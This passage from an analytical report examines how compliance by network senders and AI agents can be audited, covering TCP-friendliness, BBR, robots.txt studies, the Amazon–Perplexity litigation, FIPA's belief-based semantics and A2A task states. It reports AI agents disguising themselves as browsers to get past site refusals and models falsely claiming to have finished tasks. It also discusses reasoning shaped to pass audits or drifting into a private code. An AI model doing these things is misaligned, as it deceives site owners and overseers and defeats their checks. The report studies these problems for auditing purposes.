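This concern led to the norm that traffic should be "TCP-friendly". A flow, meaning one stream of packets between two computers, should use no more capacity over the long run than a standard TCP flow would under the same loss rate, round-trip time and packet size. A flow that holds 3 Mbit/s under the conditions above uses about twice what the formula allows. But "the long run" has no fixed length, so an auditor would have to decide how many seconds of excess count as a breach.

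In 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) replaced its guidance for new congestion-control methods with RFC 9743, *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, edited by Duke and Fairhurst. The RFC does not require strict friendliness to Reno or to CUBIC, the Linux default. Reviewers consider whether a new method could harm other flows more than the existing standards do, counting added delay and packet loss as harm, as well as lost capacity. They must also assess whether the method could starve other flows.

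Most of the document's many capitalised MUSTs apply to the people who propose and review a method. The IETF community "MUST consider" each criterion, yet Duke and Fairhurst generally set no acceptable thresholds and no formal requirement to document the results. An auditor can easily check one requirement, which is that the abstract of each new specification must state whether the IETF agrees that the method is safe for the internet. However, the auditor can't determine from that statement how any particular sender behaves.

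Developers don't have to wait for this review, either. CUBIC appeared in a research paper in 2008 and became the Linux default, but the IETF did not publish it as a proposed standard until 2023. Duke and Fairhurst acknowledge that IETF publication does not control what developers deploy.

### How BBR shared links with older methods

Google's BBR, from 2016, also spread before any standard existed. It estimates the path's capacity and shortest round-trip time, and sets its sending rate from these instead of waiting for losses. This helps on wireless links, where radio interference can destroy 1% of packets even when nobody else is using the link. Reno would still slow to 1.4 Mbit/s there, as in the example above.

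The first version of BBR shared network capacity badly. In tests in 2017, Hock, Bless and Zitterbart found that several BBR flows caused sustained packet loss when the router's buffer was small. Duke and Fairhurst put the threshold at roughly one and a half times the bandwidth-delay product, which is the amount of data that fills the path. For a 100 Mbit/s link with a 40-millisecond round trip, the product is 500 kilobytes, so any buffer under about 750 kilobytes would have been too small.

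In *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (2019), Ware and colleagues reported that one BBR flow could take 40% of a link while up to 16 Reno or CUBIC flows shared the rest. An equal share among 17 flows would be about 6%. BBR caps how much data it keeps in transit. When the Reno or CUBIC flows filled the buffer, this cap determined BBR's share, and it did not shrink as more competitors joined.

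Google changed later versions of BBR to respond to losses, and Duke and Fairhurst report that this fixed the problem of sustained loss. Capacity sharing improved less. *Promises and Potential of BBRv3* (Zeynali and colleagues, 2024) tested the third version, which Google released in 2023, and found that it still struggled to share capacity fairly with CUBIC across a wide range of conditions. By then BBR was carrying much of Google's own traffic.

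### Equal shares or limited harm

These results count as failures only if flows ought to get equal shares. Bob Briscoe attacked that assumption in *Flow Rate Fairness: Dismantling a Religion* (2007). Equal shares divide capacity among flows rather than people, so a download program that opens ten connections gets ten shares, even if each connection is TCP-friendly.

Ware and colleagues proposed measuring harm instead, in another 2019 paper, *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index*. If a flow gets x when it runs alone and y beside a competitor, the harm to its throughput is

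(x − y) / x

and for delay, where a larger number is worse, it is (y − x) / y. Suppose a CUBIC download gets 10 Mbit/s alone, 5 beside another CUBIC flow, and 3 beside a flow using some new method. CUBIC does a harm of 0.5 to its own kind and the new method does 0.7, so the new method fails. The measure also catches a method that takes exactly half the link but raises the delay on a video call from 30 to 120 milliseconds, a harm of 0.75 that a test of equal shares would miss.

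Harm is the better test before deployment, because it covers what users notice and doesn't require every new method to imitate Reno. It is much less useful for auditing live traffic, because nobody knows what a flow would have achieved alone on a busy link. An investigator would need to recreate the conditions in a laboratory. Briscoe's objection also still applies, since a program can still open more connections.

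### Who can observe a breach

The sender's own computer has the best evidence, because it records its window, losses and round-trip times. A router at the congested point can measure how fast a flow arrives and how many of its packets the router drops. The router's operator also needs the round-trip time to apply the formula, but this is harder to estimate for QUIC, a newer protocol that many websites use, because QUIC encrypts its acknowledgements. A competing sender can detect only the loss of its own packets.

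Outsiders can learn more by testing. In *Prudentia* (2024), Philip and colleagues ran pairs of live internet services through a shared bottleneck. On average, the losing service got 72% of its fair share, and one file-distribution service left some competitors with as little as 16%. Without anyone's logs or source code, the testers could show that a service crowded others out, but not whether the cause was its congestion control, its number of connections or some other design choice.

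Operators can also protect their networks without proving that a sender broke the rules. Some routers give each flow a separate queue, so that an aggressive sender mostly delays its own packets. Others have what Duke and Fairhurst call circuit breakers, which detect excessive congestion and cut off or slow the flow that causes it.

Most senders comply because their operating system handles congestion control, so an AI agent that opens an ordinary web connection gets it automatically. But TCP only limits how fast packets are sent. It doesn't stop an agent from requesting the same hotel's prices forty times, so websites need other signals to prevent that.

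### Telling automated visitors to stay out

A website can publish a text file called robots.txt that lists which pages automated visitors should avoid. Martijn Koster devised the method in 1994, and the IETF standardised it in 2022 as RFC 9309. A site that wants to keep one crawler away from its prices would write:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /prices/
```

A crawler is software that collects web pages automatically. It checks a site's robots.txt file for rules under its own name, or under an asterisk if there are none, and follows the rule that matches the most characters of the page's address. RFC 9309 states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". The server will still send a disallowed page to a crawler that requests it. Because the file is public, it also reveals the addresses the owner wants visitors to avoid.

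Under RFC 9309, if a server answers the request for robots.txt with an error code from 400 to 499, the crawler may treat the whole site as open. A site that uses these errors to block a crawler from everything, including robots.txt, therefore gives it no instruction under the RFC to stay away.

Web servers can also refuse individual requests. Code 403 means the server understood the request but will not fulfil it. Code 429 means the visitor has sent too many requests. The server can add a Retry-After field with the number of seconds to wait.

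| Signal | What the visitor should do | Evidence of a breach in the site's log |
|---|---|---|
| Disallow in robots.txt | Not fetch the listed pages | The named crawler fetches a listed page |
| 403 | Not repeat the request automatically with the same credentials | The same visitor keeps sending it |
| 429 with "Retry-After: 120" | Wait 120 seconds | The same visitor returns after 40 seconds |

Like the 2-second booking rule, the last row has a visible trigger and a time limit. It is weaker in one respect, because the HTTP standard describes how long the client "ought to" wait but doesn't strictly require it to wait. In all three rows, it is hard to know who the visitor is. A crawler can change its name or network address between requests and appear in the log as two visitors who each behaved well.

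### The compliance record

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) is a study of 130 self-declared bots that visited one university's websites over 40 days. The researchers changed the sites' robots.txt files, from a request to slow down to a complete ban, and compared how the bots responded. Bots were less likely to comply as the rules became stricter. Crawlers from search-optimisation companies complied most, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search crawlers.

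That ranking is more favorable to AI companies than most reporting has been, but the study also found that AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt. A crawler can comply by accident, for instance if it visits so seldom that it never exceeds the requested pace. The study's measure of compliance with a complete ban is also flawed. It divides a bot's requests for robots.txt by all its requests, so a perfect bot scores 1, but a bot that fetched the file nine times and one forbidden page would still score 0.9 despite breaking the ban.

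The study could classify only bots that gave a name. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a paper on identifying agents by their behaviour, cites work documenting widespread violations by bots that serve language models. It also cites an observation by the network company Cloudflare that Perplexity, an AI search company, got around robots.txt by posing as an ordinary browser. Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that it had set up new, unlisted websites whose robots.txt files banned all bots, asked Perplexity about them, and received detailed answers. Perplexity disputed the findings and argued that fetching a page for a user differs from crawling. Cloudflare sells bot-blocking services, so it has an interest in the result, but anyone could repeat this kind of test.

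Agents that act for a user have since become much more common. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online shops are for agents, cites network data showing that crawling triggered by users' actions grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. The companies that run these agents disagree about whether they should follow robots.txt. In 2025, Google and Perplexity stated in their documentation that their user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file, while Anthropic told site owners that they could use it to block its equivalent.

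Websites have begun to enforce their preferences about AI agents. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) tested the 10,000 most popular sites, and a sample of less popular ones, by visiting them under 15 declared identities. It compared each visit with one from a browser that differed only in its declared identity, so any difference in the response could be traced to the name. Between a fifth and a quarter of the sites refused a declared AI agent. A few intermediaries made most of these decisions, based on a name the agent could not prove was its own. Sites admitted Anthropic's fetcher, whose identity they could verify.

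An earlier measurement cited in *Whose Agent Are You?* found active blocking on only 2% of the top 10,000 sites. The two measurements probably counted different things, so they don't show a tenfold rise. The newer one does show that agents lose access to a large part of the web if they identify themselves honestly, but usually keep it if they pose as Chrome.

### Proving who is visiting

The name a visitor gives is a line of text that anyone can copy. Site owners can check it against a list of network addresses published by the crawler's operator, but these lists go out of date, and operators often share addresses with other customers of the same cloud company. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group, which began in 2025, is developing a stronger method based on digital signatures:

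1. The operator publishes a public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. Its agent signs parts of each request with the matching private key, including the name of the site it is visiting and the time at which the signature expires.
3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.

A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who held the operator's private key. A website's owner can write anything into an ordinary log but can't forge the operator's signature, so a stored signed request is good evidence even for an auditor who trusts neither side. It proves only what the agent signed, so a signature that covers just the site's name and the time proves a visit but not which page the agent requested.

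Signatures stop one agent from impersonating another, but they don't help a site detect an agent that doesn't sign and looks like a person. A site that blocked all unsigned traffic would also block nearly all its human visitors. The duty to identify oneself therefore has the same weakness as a duty to report a hidden error, because an agent can break either one and leave a log that looks normal.

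A second IETF group, AIPREF, works on what visitors may do with a page after they have fetched it. Its 2025 drafts let a site attach a preference to its content, in robots.txt or in the server's reply, such as "train-ai=n" for content that the owner does not want companies to use for training AI models. Without such preferences, robots.txt can only allow or forbid a visit, so an owner who wants to appear in search results but not in training data has to guess which crawler does which job. Compliance with a preference is harder to observe than a visit, which appears in the site's log, because training happens inside a company, perhaps months later, and the preference alone gives the owner no right to inspect it.

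*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) goes further and proposes replacing robots.txt with a file called agents.txt. A site would set separate terms for personal agents, subscribers' agents and training crawlers, such as a limit of 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a day for a personal agent. The paper contrasts this with the "honor system" of robots.txt, because the server would apply the terms automatically based on the identity and purpose an agent declares. The server can easily enforce the terms once it knows an agent's purpose, but a training crawler has an obvious reason to call itself a personal agent, and a signature can prove only who sent a request. Similarly, the paper's example file refuses an agent named "malicious-bot", which wouldn't stop an attacker that declared a different name.

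### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A current lawsuit concerns whether an agent must identify itself when it acts for a user. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose Assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently" in the Amazon store (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). According to Search Engine Journal, Amazon wanted Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Chrome and to identify its agents. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a user has that user's permissions.

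Amazon sued Perplexity in November. Its central allegation was that Perplexity failed to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking law of 1986, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon, reasoning that a customer's permission could not replace Amazon's. The appeals court suspended the order about a week later (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

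On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the anti-hacking law to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges concluded that it was the customer who "accessed" Amazon, with the Assistant as a tool, because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the customer's browser to carry out.

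Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that the result depends heavily on those facts, and might be the opposite for an agent that ran on its maker's servers and contacted the shop from there, or that had more autonomy. Two agents could therefore send Amazon the same clicks but have different legal positions because of where their software runs, and Amazon couldn't tell them apart from its log of the clicks alone.

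The judges confined the ruling to the two anti-hacking laws, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), so it did not decide that agents may ignore a website owner's wishes. In comments below the article, the law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote from the ruling that leaves Amazon free to regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. Regulating access that way would move the duty from the company that designed the agent to a customer who may never have read the terms.

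Several digital-rights groups had supported Perplexity's side of the appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation filed its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) with the browser maker Mozilla and others. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also asked the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. In the same comments on McCarthy's article, Goldman says that people risk liability for ordinary browsing if every site can create a legal barrier by announcing one. But Goldman also says that Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and that site owners need some power to refuse access in order to fend off attacks.

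Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the judges left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon relies on contract law in the complaint and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, citing server evidence that contradicts what Perplexity told the judges.

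Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's assistant, the evening before. An Amazon spokesperson argued that agents should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food-delivery apps should with restaurants. Amazon also complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. Amazon could evidently recognise Muse anyway, since customers who used it saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching Amazon's terms.

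The comparison with delivery apps supports a duty to identify oneself better than it supports a duty to leave. A restaurant that knows an order comes from an app can set terms, such as a separate queue, and still serve the customer. An agent that identifies itself to a shop lets the shop do the same, with little inconvenience to the user. Obeying every refusal inconveniences the user much more, particularly when the shop also earns money from advertisements that an agent skips. Robots.txt is poorly suited to settling this, because Koster designed it for crawlers that collect pages in bulk, and a rule under an agent's name applies equally to one purchase and a million page views. But as long as so many sites refuse any agent that gives its name, a rule that requires openness only from the agent will mostly disadvantage the companies that follow it.

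## FIPA's agent language and the problem of checking intentions

From the late 1990s, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit association in Geneva, tried to standardise a language in which agents from different makers could offer tasks, accept them and explain refusals. Site owners can use a robots.txt file to ask visitors to stay away, but it doesn't support these exchanges between agents. FIPA specified both the format and the meaning of the messages. Many of its rules concern what the sender believes and intends, so compliance is very hard to audit.

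The language follows speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats speaking as a kind of action. A person who says "I promise", for example, makes a promise by saying it. Much of the language came from Arcol, which *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals* submitted for standardisation. France Télécom had developed Arcol for software that converses with a single user. Designers can reasonably assume that such software tells its user the truth, but that assumption is much less safe for agents whose owners compete.

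### Requests, answers and bids

FIPA (2002) defines 22 types of message in its *Communicative Act Library Specification*. Six of them cover most simple exchanges.

| Message | What the sender tells the receiver |
|---|---|
| inform | A statement is true |
| request | The sender wants the receiver to do something |
| agree | The sender intends to do what the receiver requested, perhaps once some condition holds |
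| refuse | The sender can't do it and doesn't intend to, for a stated reason |
| cancel | The sender no longer wants something it requested earlier |
| not-understood | The sender could not make sense of the receiver's message, for a stated reason |

The only message type an agent needs to support is "not-understood", but it must follow FIPA's definition of any other type it uses. A hotel's agent that receives a "cancel" message learns only that the travel company's agent no longer wants a booking changed. To stop a change already under way, the travel company's agent has to send a new request, which the hotel's agent is free to ignore.

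FIPA also standardised sequences of messages. The best known is the Contract Net, which the computer scientist Reid Smith devised around 1980 to divide work among computers. One agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the first agent chooses a bid. The exchange below extends FIPA's example of an agent that wants to buy 50 boxes of plums.

| Message | Sender | Content |
|---|---|---|
| call for proposals | Shop | Asks two growers to sell 50 boxes for less than $10 |
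| refuse | Grower B | Can't sell, because it has no plums left |
| propose | Grower A | Offers 50 boxes for $5 |
| accept-proposal | Shop | Wants grower A to go ahead |
| inform | Grower A | Delivery is complete |

An auditor can easily check the order of these messages. But under FIPA's definition, when grower A sends "propose", it only tells the shop that it will intend to make the sale once the shop wants it to. If the grower meant this at the time and changed its mind an hour later, it used the message correctly, even though the shop has no plums.

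### What "inform" requires

FIPA sets this condition for an agent i that informs an agent j of a statement φ:

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j already believes either that φ is true or that it is false, and Uifⱼφ means that j leans one way without being certain. The symbols ∧, ¬ and ∨ stand for "and", "not" and "or". The hotel's agent may therefore inform the travel company's agent that Wednesday is full only if it believes this and does not believe that the other agent already has a view on it.

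The second part of the condition has odd results. Two agents that have just settled on a price can't use "inform" to repeat it and close the deal, because each believes the other already knows it. To correct the receiver's mistaken belief, the sender has to use a different message, "disconfirm". The sender must also intend the receiver to come to believe φ, although the receiver may decide not to trust the sender.

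Most other message types build on "inform". Agreeing means informing the receiver of an intention, and refusing includes informing it that the sender has no such intention. The whole language therefore requires sincerity. FIPA acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but treats these cases as outside the specification's scope.

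### Wooldridge's argument

Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked whether an independent observer could determine that an agent conforms to such a language. In outline, his argument runs:

1. FIPA's definitions constrain the sender. An agent uses "inform" correctly only if it believes the content.
2. To test conformance, someone must therefore show that the agent had the required beliefs when it sent the message.
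3. An outside tester sees only the agent's behaviour or, at best, its program.
4. Nobody has an agreed way to read FIPA's beliefs and intentions from an arbitrary program.
5. The tester therefore can't verify that the agent conforms.

FIPA conceded the practical point. Its specification describes conformance testing as "not a problem which has been solved" and leaves it to further work.

The fourth premise is the important one. The argument depends only on whether the standard defines what would count as a belief, not on whether programs really have beliefs. Even with a definition, a tester might face a second obstacle, because FIPA's logic is too expressive for any algorithm to decide every question about what follows from an agent's beliefs.

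Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, offered his own definition, which replaces belief with knowledge. Two states of the whole system look the same to an agent if its memory and its position in its program are the same in both. The agent knows φ if φ is true in every state that looks the same to it as the current one.

Suppose the hotel's agent stores a flag that reads "full" or "free". The agent knows that the hotel is full whenever the flag reads "full", provided the flag can read "full" only when no rooms are left. But if a receptionist can cancel a booking without updating the flag, the agent never knows that the hotel is full. A tester can find out which case applies by analysing the software, but this requires the agent's program and a model of everything that could change the bookings, and a competitor is unlikely to provide either.

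Another solution is for everyone to write their agents in one programming language. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, by Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, defines how messages affect agents written in AgentSpeak, a language in which beliefs are an explicit part of the program. A standard based on this approach would exclude nearly all of today's agents, which run on language models.

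### Meaning as a public commitment

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, argued that FIPA was wrong to define a message's meaning by what its sender privately thinks. *The Civilization Framework* (2026), a proposal for communication between people's personal agents, sums up his criticism: "a standard whose compliance cannot be tested is no standard". Singh proposed defining a message by the public commitment it creates. People already treat many promises this way, as when a bidder at an auction owes the price even if the bid was a bluff.

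Researchers in this tradition write a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

which means that the debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition comes true. In the plum exchange, grower A's proposal could create this commitment:

C(grower A, shop, the shop accepts by 10:00 on Monday, 50 boxes arrive by noon on Friday)

*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* sets out the states a commitment can pass through. The table applies them to the plums.

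| Entry in the log | State of grower A's commitment |
|---|---|
| Grower A proposes | Conditional: grower A owes nothing yet |
| 10:00 on Monday passes and the shop has not accepted | Expired |
| The shop accepts in time | Detached: grower A now owes the plums |
| The plums arrive on Thursday | Discharged |
| The shop tells grower A not to bother | Released |
| Noon on Friday passes without a delivery or a release | Violated |
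| Grower A cancels after the shop has accepted | Violated |

Now the grower that changes its mind after an hour is in breach. The shop has obligations too. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) describes a sale in which the buyer's acceptance also commits the buyer to pay.

A log can show a violation of the booking rule only because the rule sets a deadline. FIPA's "request-when" message has no deadline. An agent uses it to ask another agent to act when some condition becomes true, but the message doesn't specify how often the receiver must check the condition or how soon it must then act.

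### Judging a commitment from the log

In *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*, Venkatraman and Singh showed how an observer could check commitments from messages alone. In their example, a fish market auctioneer announces a price for a bucket of fish. If exactly one bidder answers "Yes", that bidder must buy and the auctioneer must sell. If nobody does, the auctioneer lowers the price, and if several do, the auctioneer raises it.

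The observer needs to know the order of the messages, but the agents may not share a clock. Each agent therefore keeps a list of counters, one per agent, and attaches it to every message. It advances its own counter at each step and, when a message arrives, raises the other counters to match any higher values in the attached list. One message came after another if none of the counters in its list is lower and at least one is higher.

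In the example, the auctioneer offers the fish for 50 with the counters [1,0,0]. The first bidder answers "No" with [1,2,0], which shows that the answer came after the offer. The second bidder answers "No" with [2,0,2]. Each answer is higher than the other in at least one counter, so the observer can't tell which bidder answered first. The order doesn't matter in the fish market, but it would under a first-come, first-served rule. The counters also don't measure time, so checking a Friday deadline still requires a real clock.

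An observer can judge only from the messages it has. Suppose a bidder answers "Yes" and the auctioneer raises the price, claiming that someone else also said "Yes". The bidder can't check this without the other bidders' logs. Venkatraman and Singh allow for agents that pool their evidence, but they assume that nobody forges the counters, which is a strong assumption when the agents' owners are in a dispute.

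Venkatraman and Singh add that a clean log doesn't verify an agent's design, because the agent may misbehave in some other situation.

### Three hard cases

For "inform" to have a public meaning, it has to commit the sender to something, most obviously the truth of the statement. Fornara, Vigano and Colombetti (2004) defined a library of messages by their effects on commitments while keeping a syntax compatible with FIPA's, so developers could change what the messages mean without replacing their format. The commitment-based and FIPA definitions of "inform" give different results when the sender's belief is false.

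Suppose the hotel's agent reports that a room is free on Wednesday, but its copy of the bookings is an hour old and the last room has just been taken. Under FIPA's definition the agent did nothing wrong, because it believed what it said. Under the commitment definition it has broken its commitment, and the reservation system's log is enough to prove it. The travel company relied on the statement and the hotel was better placed to check it, which is a reason to hold even an honest agent responsible. A standard could soften the rule by letting the agent commit only to what its records showed at a stated time.

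Next, suppose the agent believes that Wednesday is free but says it is full, to keep the room for a better customer, and the statement turns out to be true because someone has just booked the room. This lie violates FIPA's definition, but an auditor can't detect it. It doesn't violate the commitment definition, because the statement was true. If the agent lies this way over hundreds of statements, the bookings will usually show that some were false, so an auditor who samples enough of them may find a pattern that no single message reveals.

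The most awkward case is a refusal with an invented reason. If the agent says it refused because "Wednesday is full" when the log shows four empty rooms, the false reason is a breach under the commitment definition. But the agent could easily give a reason that is true but had nothing to do with its decision, such as a staff shortage. Even FIPA's formal model does not always exclude this. For "reject-proposal", the message that turns down a bid, it requires only that the sender believed the reason, because FIPA considered it hard to relate cause to effect. An agent can also satisfy the format of "refuse" without explaining anything, by giving the constant "true" as its reason.

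A standard could require an agent that refuses a request to choose from a list of reasons that an auditor can check against records, such as "no room available" or "insufficient funds". The auditor could then catch false reasons, but not true ones used as a pretext. To prevent unfair refusals, the standard would do better to state when an agent must accept, because an auditor can check whether the agent followed that rule without knowing why it refused.

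### Why few systems adopted the standards

JADE, a toolkit for building agents, supported FIPA's protocols early on. But FIPA's language never became the common language of agents on the internet, and researchers disagree about why.

Chopra and colleagues blame FIPA's design. They argue that definitions based on beliefs don't suit agents whose internals are hidden, and that a handful of message types can't cover every application. They also argue that FIPA described its few protocols in diagrams without a formal model, so nobody could check whether a message followed them. They have a stake in this explanation because they develop a rival approach.

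While FIPA's work was still under way, Labrou, Finin and Peng complained that arguments about meaning had "monopolized the debate" and drawn attention away from practical problems, such as how to encode messages, how to fit agents into the web, and what infrastructure they would need. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), which compares older agents with those based on language models, points out that agents using a formal language must also share a fixed vocabulary for their subject, whereas language models can work out an unfamiliar request from its wording.

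The practical explanations seem stronger for the early years. The web spread without any test of whether its users meant what they wrote, so untestable meanings alone probably would not have stopped companies from adopting a convenient standard. Those meanings would have become a serious problem once companies used the messages to settle disputes.

### Commitments for language-model agents

Agents based on language models mostly exchange ordinary sentences, which again raises the question of what an agent is obliged to do after writing "I'll take care of it". Several recent projects address this question with commitments or with evidence attached to messages.

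*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises that an agent has no means of keeping. For example, a chatbot without a scheduler may promise to remind a user tomorrow, although it will not run again until the user writes. The paper's checker tests whether the agent has the tools to keep each promise and can act later, without having to determine whether the agent was sincere. If a suitable tool exists, the agent must also call it in the same turn.

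One study tested five models on 293 requests, such as reminders and callbacks. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, the four small open-weight models made an impossible promise or falsely claimed to have done the task in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, and mostly declined or asked a question instead. But even with the right tool, all five models sometimes promised to do the task and never called the tool.

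The same check would work on promises between agents, provided the auditor can get an accurate list of each agent's tools. It confirms only that the agent called a suitable tool and doesn't compare the details, so an agent that promised a reminder for Friday and set it for Saturday would pass. The checker also relies partly on a language model. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators, and its mistakes were mainly false alarms.

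Other work focuses on keeping a shared record. JACS's *Commitment Schema* lets two agents sign a document that states what one of them will deliver, the deadline, and the current status. The signatures prevent later disputes about what they agreed. *G2CP* (2026) draws on the idea of social commitments and replaces free text with operations on a shared graph of facts. All its agents use a single copy of the graph, which will be difficult to arrange between competitors.

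Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, addresses false reports about past events. When an agent claims that "the tests passed" or "a person approved this refund", it attaches entries from a log that it can't write to. The receiving agent checks these entries and marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the sender's report is never marked as proven.

In Ghosh's benchmark of 926 messages, 712 contained lies. The system accepted 10 of them, all citing a real event that a later one had undone, such as a test that passed before someone changed the code. Plain Agent2Agent, which does not check such claims, accepted all 712. These results depend on the log's operator being honest, and Ghosh designed both the system and the benchmark. The method would also be little help with the hotel's refusal. It can prove that something happened, but not that a state still holds or that something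 is absent, and "no rooms are free" would require proving both.

Commitments also require the two sides to use words in the same way. Two hotels' agents might both call Wednesday "full", one because every room is booked and the other because only the suites remain, and neither would be lying. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing agents on the same events and certifying only the terms on which they rarely disagree. Restricting agents to certified terms reduced disagreement by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. The test compares how agents use a word, so it doesn't require access to their beliefs.

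### Reading beliefs from a language model

Wooldridge assumed that a tester would have at most an agent's program and nobody could read beliefs from it. Researchers can now train a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a language model's internal activity whether the model treats a sentence as true. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Probes and written reasoning both provide evidence of what an agent believed when it sent a message, which weakens the fourth premise.

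Probes don't yet provide the agreed method that a standard would need. Two probes may disagree about the same sentence, and someone would have to decide which one counts. An agent also includes more than its model. If the hotel's agent takes its answer from a booking file, it is unclear whether its "belief" is in the model, the file or the instructions that tell it which to trust. FIPA's definition of "inform" would also require the tester to establish what the agent believed about the other agent's beliefs.

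An agent's written reasoning is easier to read than its internal activity, but it is also easier to shape. A company whose agents had to pass an audit of their reasoning could train them to write reasoning that passes. Even without that incentive, the text may become harder to interpret. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* cites work by Schoen and colleagues as evidence that a single model's reasoning can drift toward a private code.

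Most outsiders also lack access, so the third premise still holds for them. A company that rents a model from a developer may not have the model's internal activity or full reasoning, and a competitor's auditor will have even less. A standard could require operators to preserve this material and release it to an investigator after a serious complaint. If the hotel agent's reasoning contained "Wednesday is free, but tell them it is full", that would be strong evidence of a lie, though the absence of such a sentence would be much weaker evidence of honesty.

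## Handing over and refusing tasks in the Agent2Agent protocol

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets one AI agent hand a task to another, even one built and run by a different company. It standardises the stages a task goes through and lets agents use ordinary language for most of what they tell each other, whereas FIPA tried to define what an agent must believe when it sends a message.

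Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 followed on 12 March 2026. *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide (Ghumare, 2026), reports that the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August. The same foundation hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, whereas A2A connects it to other agents.

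### Cards, tasks, messages and artifacts

The agent that asks for work is the client, and the agent that receives the request is the remote agent. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines four main objects:

- An agent card is a file in which a remote agent lists its name, skills, address and login requirements, usually at a fixed address on its owner's website.
- A task is a unit of work with a current state and an ID that the remote agent assigns.
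- A message is one communication between the two agents, and can contain text, files or structured data.
- An artifact is something the task produced, such as a report or a booking confirmation.

A2A assumes that agents are opaque to each other, so the client can't see the remote agent's tools, memory or plans. This lets competitors work together without revealing how their agents operate. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) points out that opacity also makes it harder to verify work and assign liability, and predicts that companies will need fuller audit trails than the protocol guarantees.

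### The life of a task

A simple task goes from submitted to working to completed. It can pause if the remote agent needs something from the client, and it can end in three other ways.

| State | What it means | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The remote agent has acknowledged the task | The client waits, checks progress or asks to cancel |
| Working | The remote agent is processing the task | As above |
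| Input required | The remote agent needs more information | The client replies under the same task ID |
| Authorisation required | The remote agent needs a credential or an approval | The remote agent explains what it needs, and the client grants, negotiates, refuses or passes on the request |
| Completed | The task finished successfully | Final |
| Failed | The task ended with an error | Final |
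| Cancelled | The task stopped before it was complete | Final |
| Rejected | The remote agent decided not to do the task | Final |

A remote agent can reject a task when it arrives or after working on it for an hour, so the "submitted" state doesn't mean that the agent has agreed to do the task. No state in A2A marks when responsibility for the work passes to the remote agent.

### Firm and soft duties

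Once a task reaches a final state, the remote agent must close its stream of updates and answer any further message on that task with an error. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the reference for Google's own version of the protocol, also requires an error when a client tries to subscribe to a finished task. An auditor can easily check compliance, because the exchange shows both that the task ended and how the agent responded afterward.

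The remote agent must also deliver updates in the order it generated them. If it serves several streams for one task, each must carry the same updates. If the remote agent allows a second stream, a client could therefore give it to an auditor, who would have a copy of the updates that the client couldn't edit.

Agents also have a firm duty not to treat a pause to request authorisation as permission. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents, quotes this rule from the specification's working draft. An agent also must not assume that a credential it receives covers later messages on the same task, unless its own implementation, the issuer or an extension of the protocol provides for that. This is harder to audit because credentials normally travel outside A2A, so an auditor would need the issuer's records to check whether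 the agent had permission.

The requirement for cancellation is much weaker. The remote agent "will attempt to cancel the task, but success is not guaranteed", so an agent that never tried to stop can send the same reply as one that tried too late.

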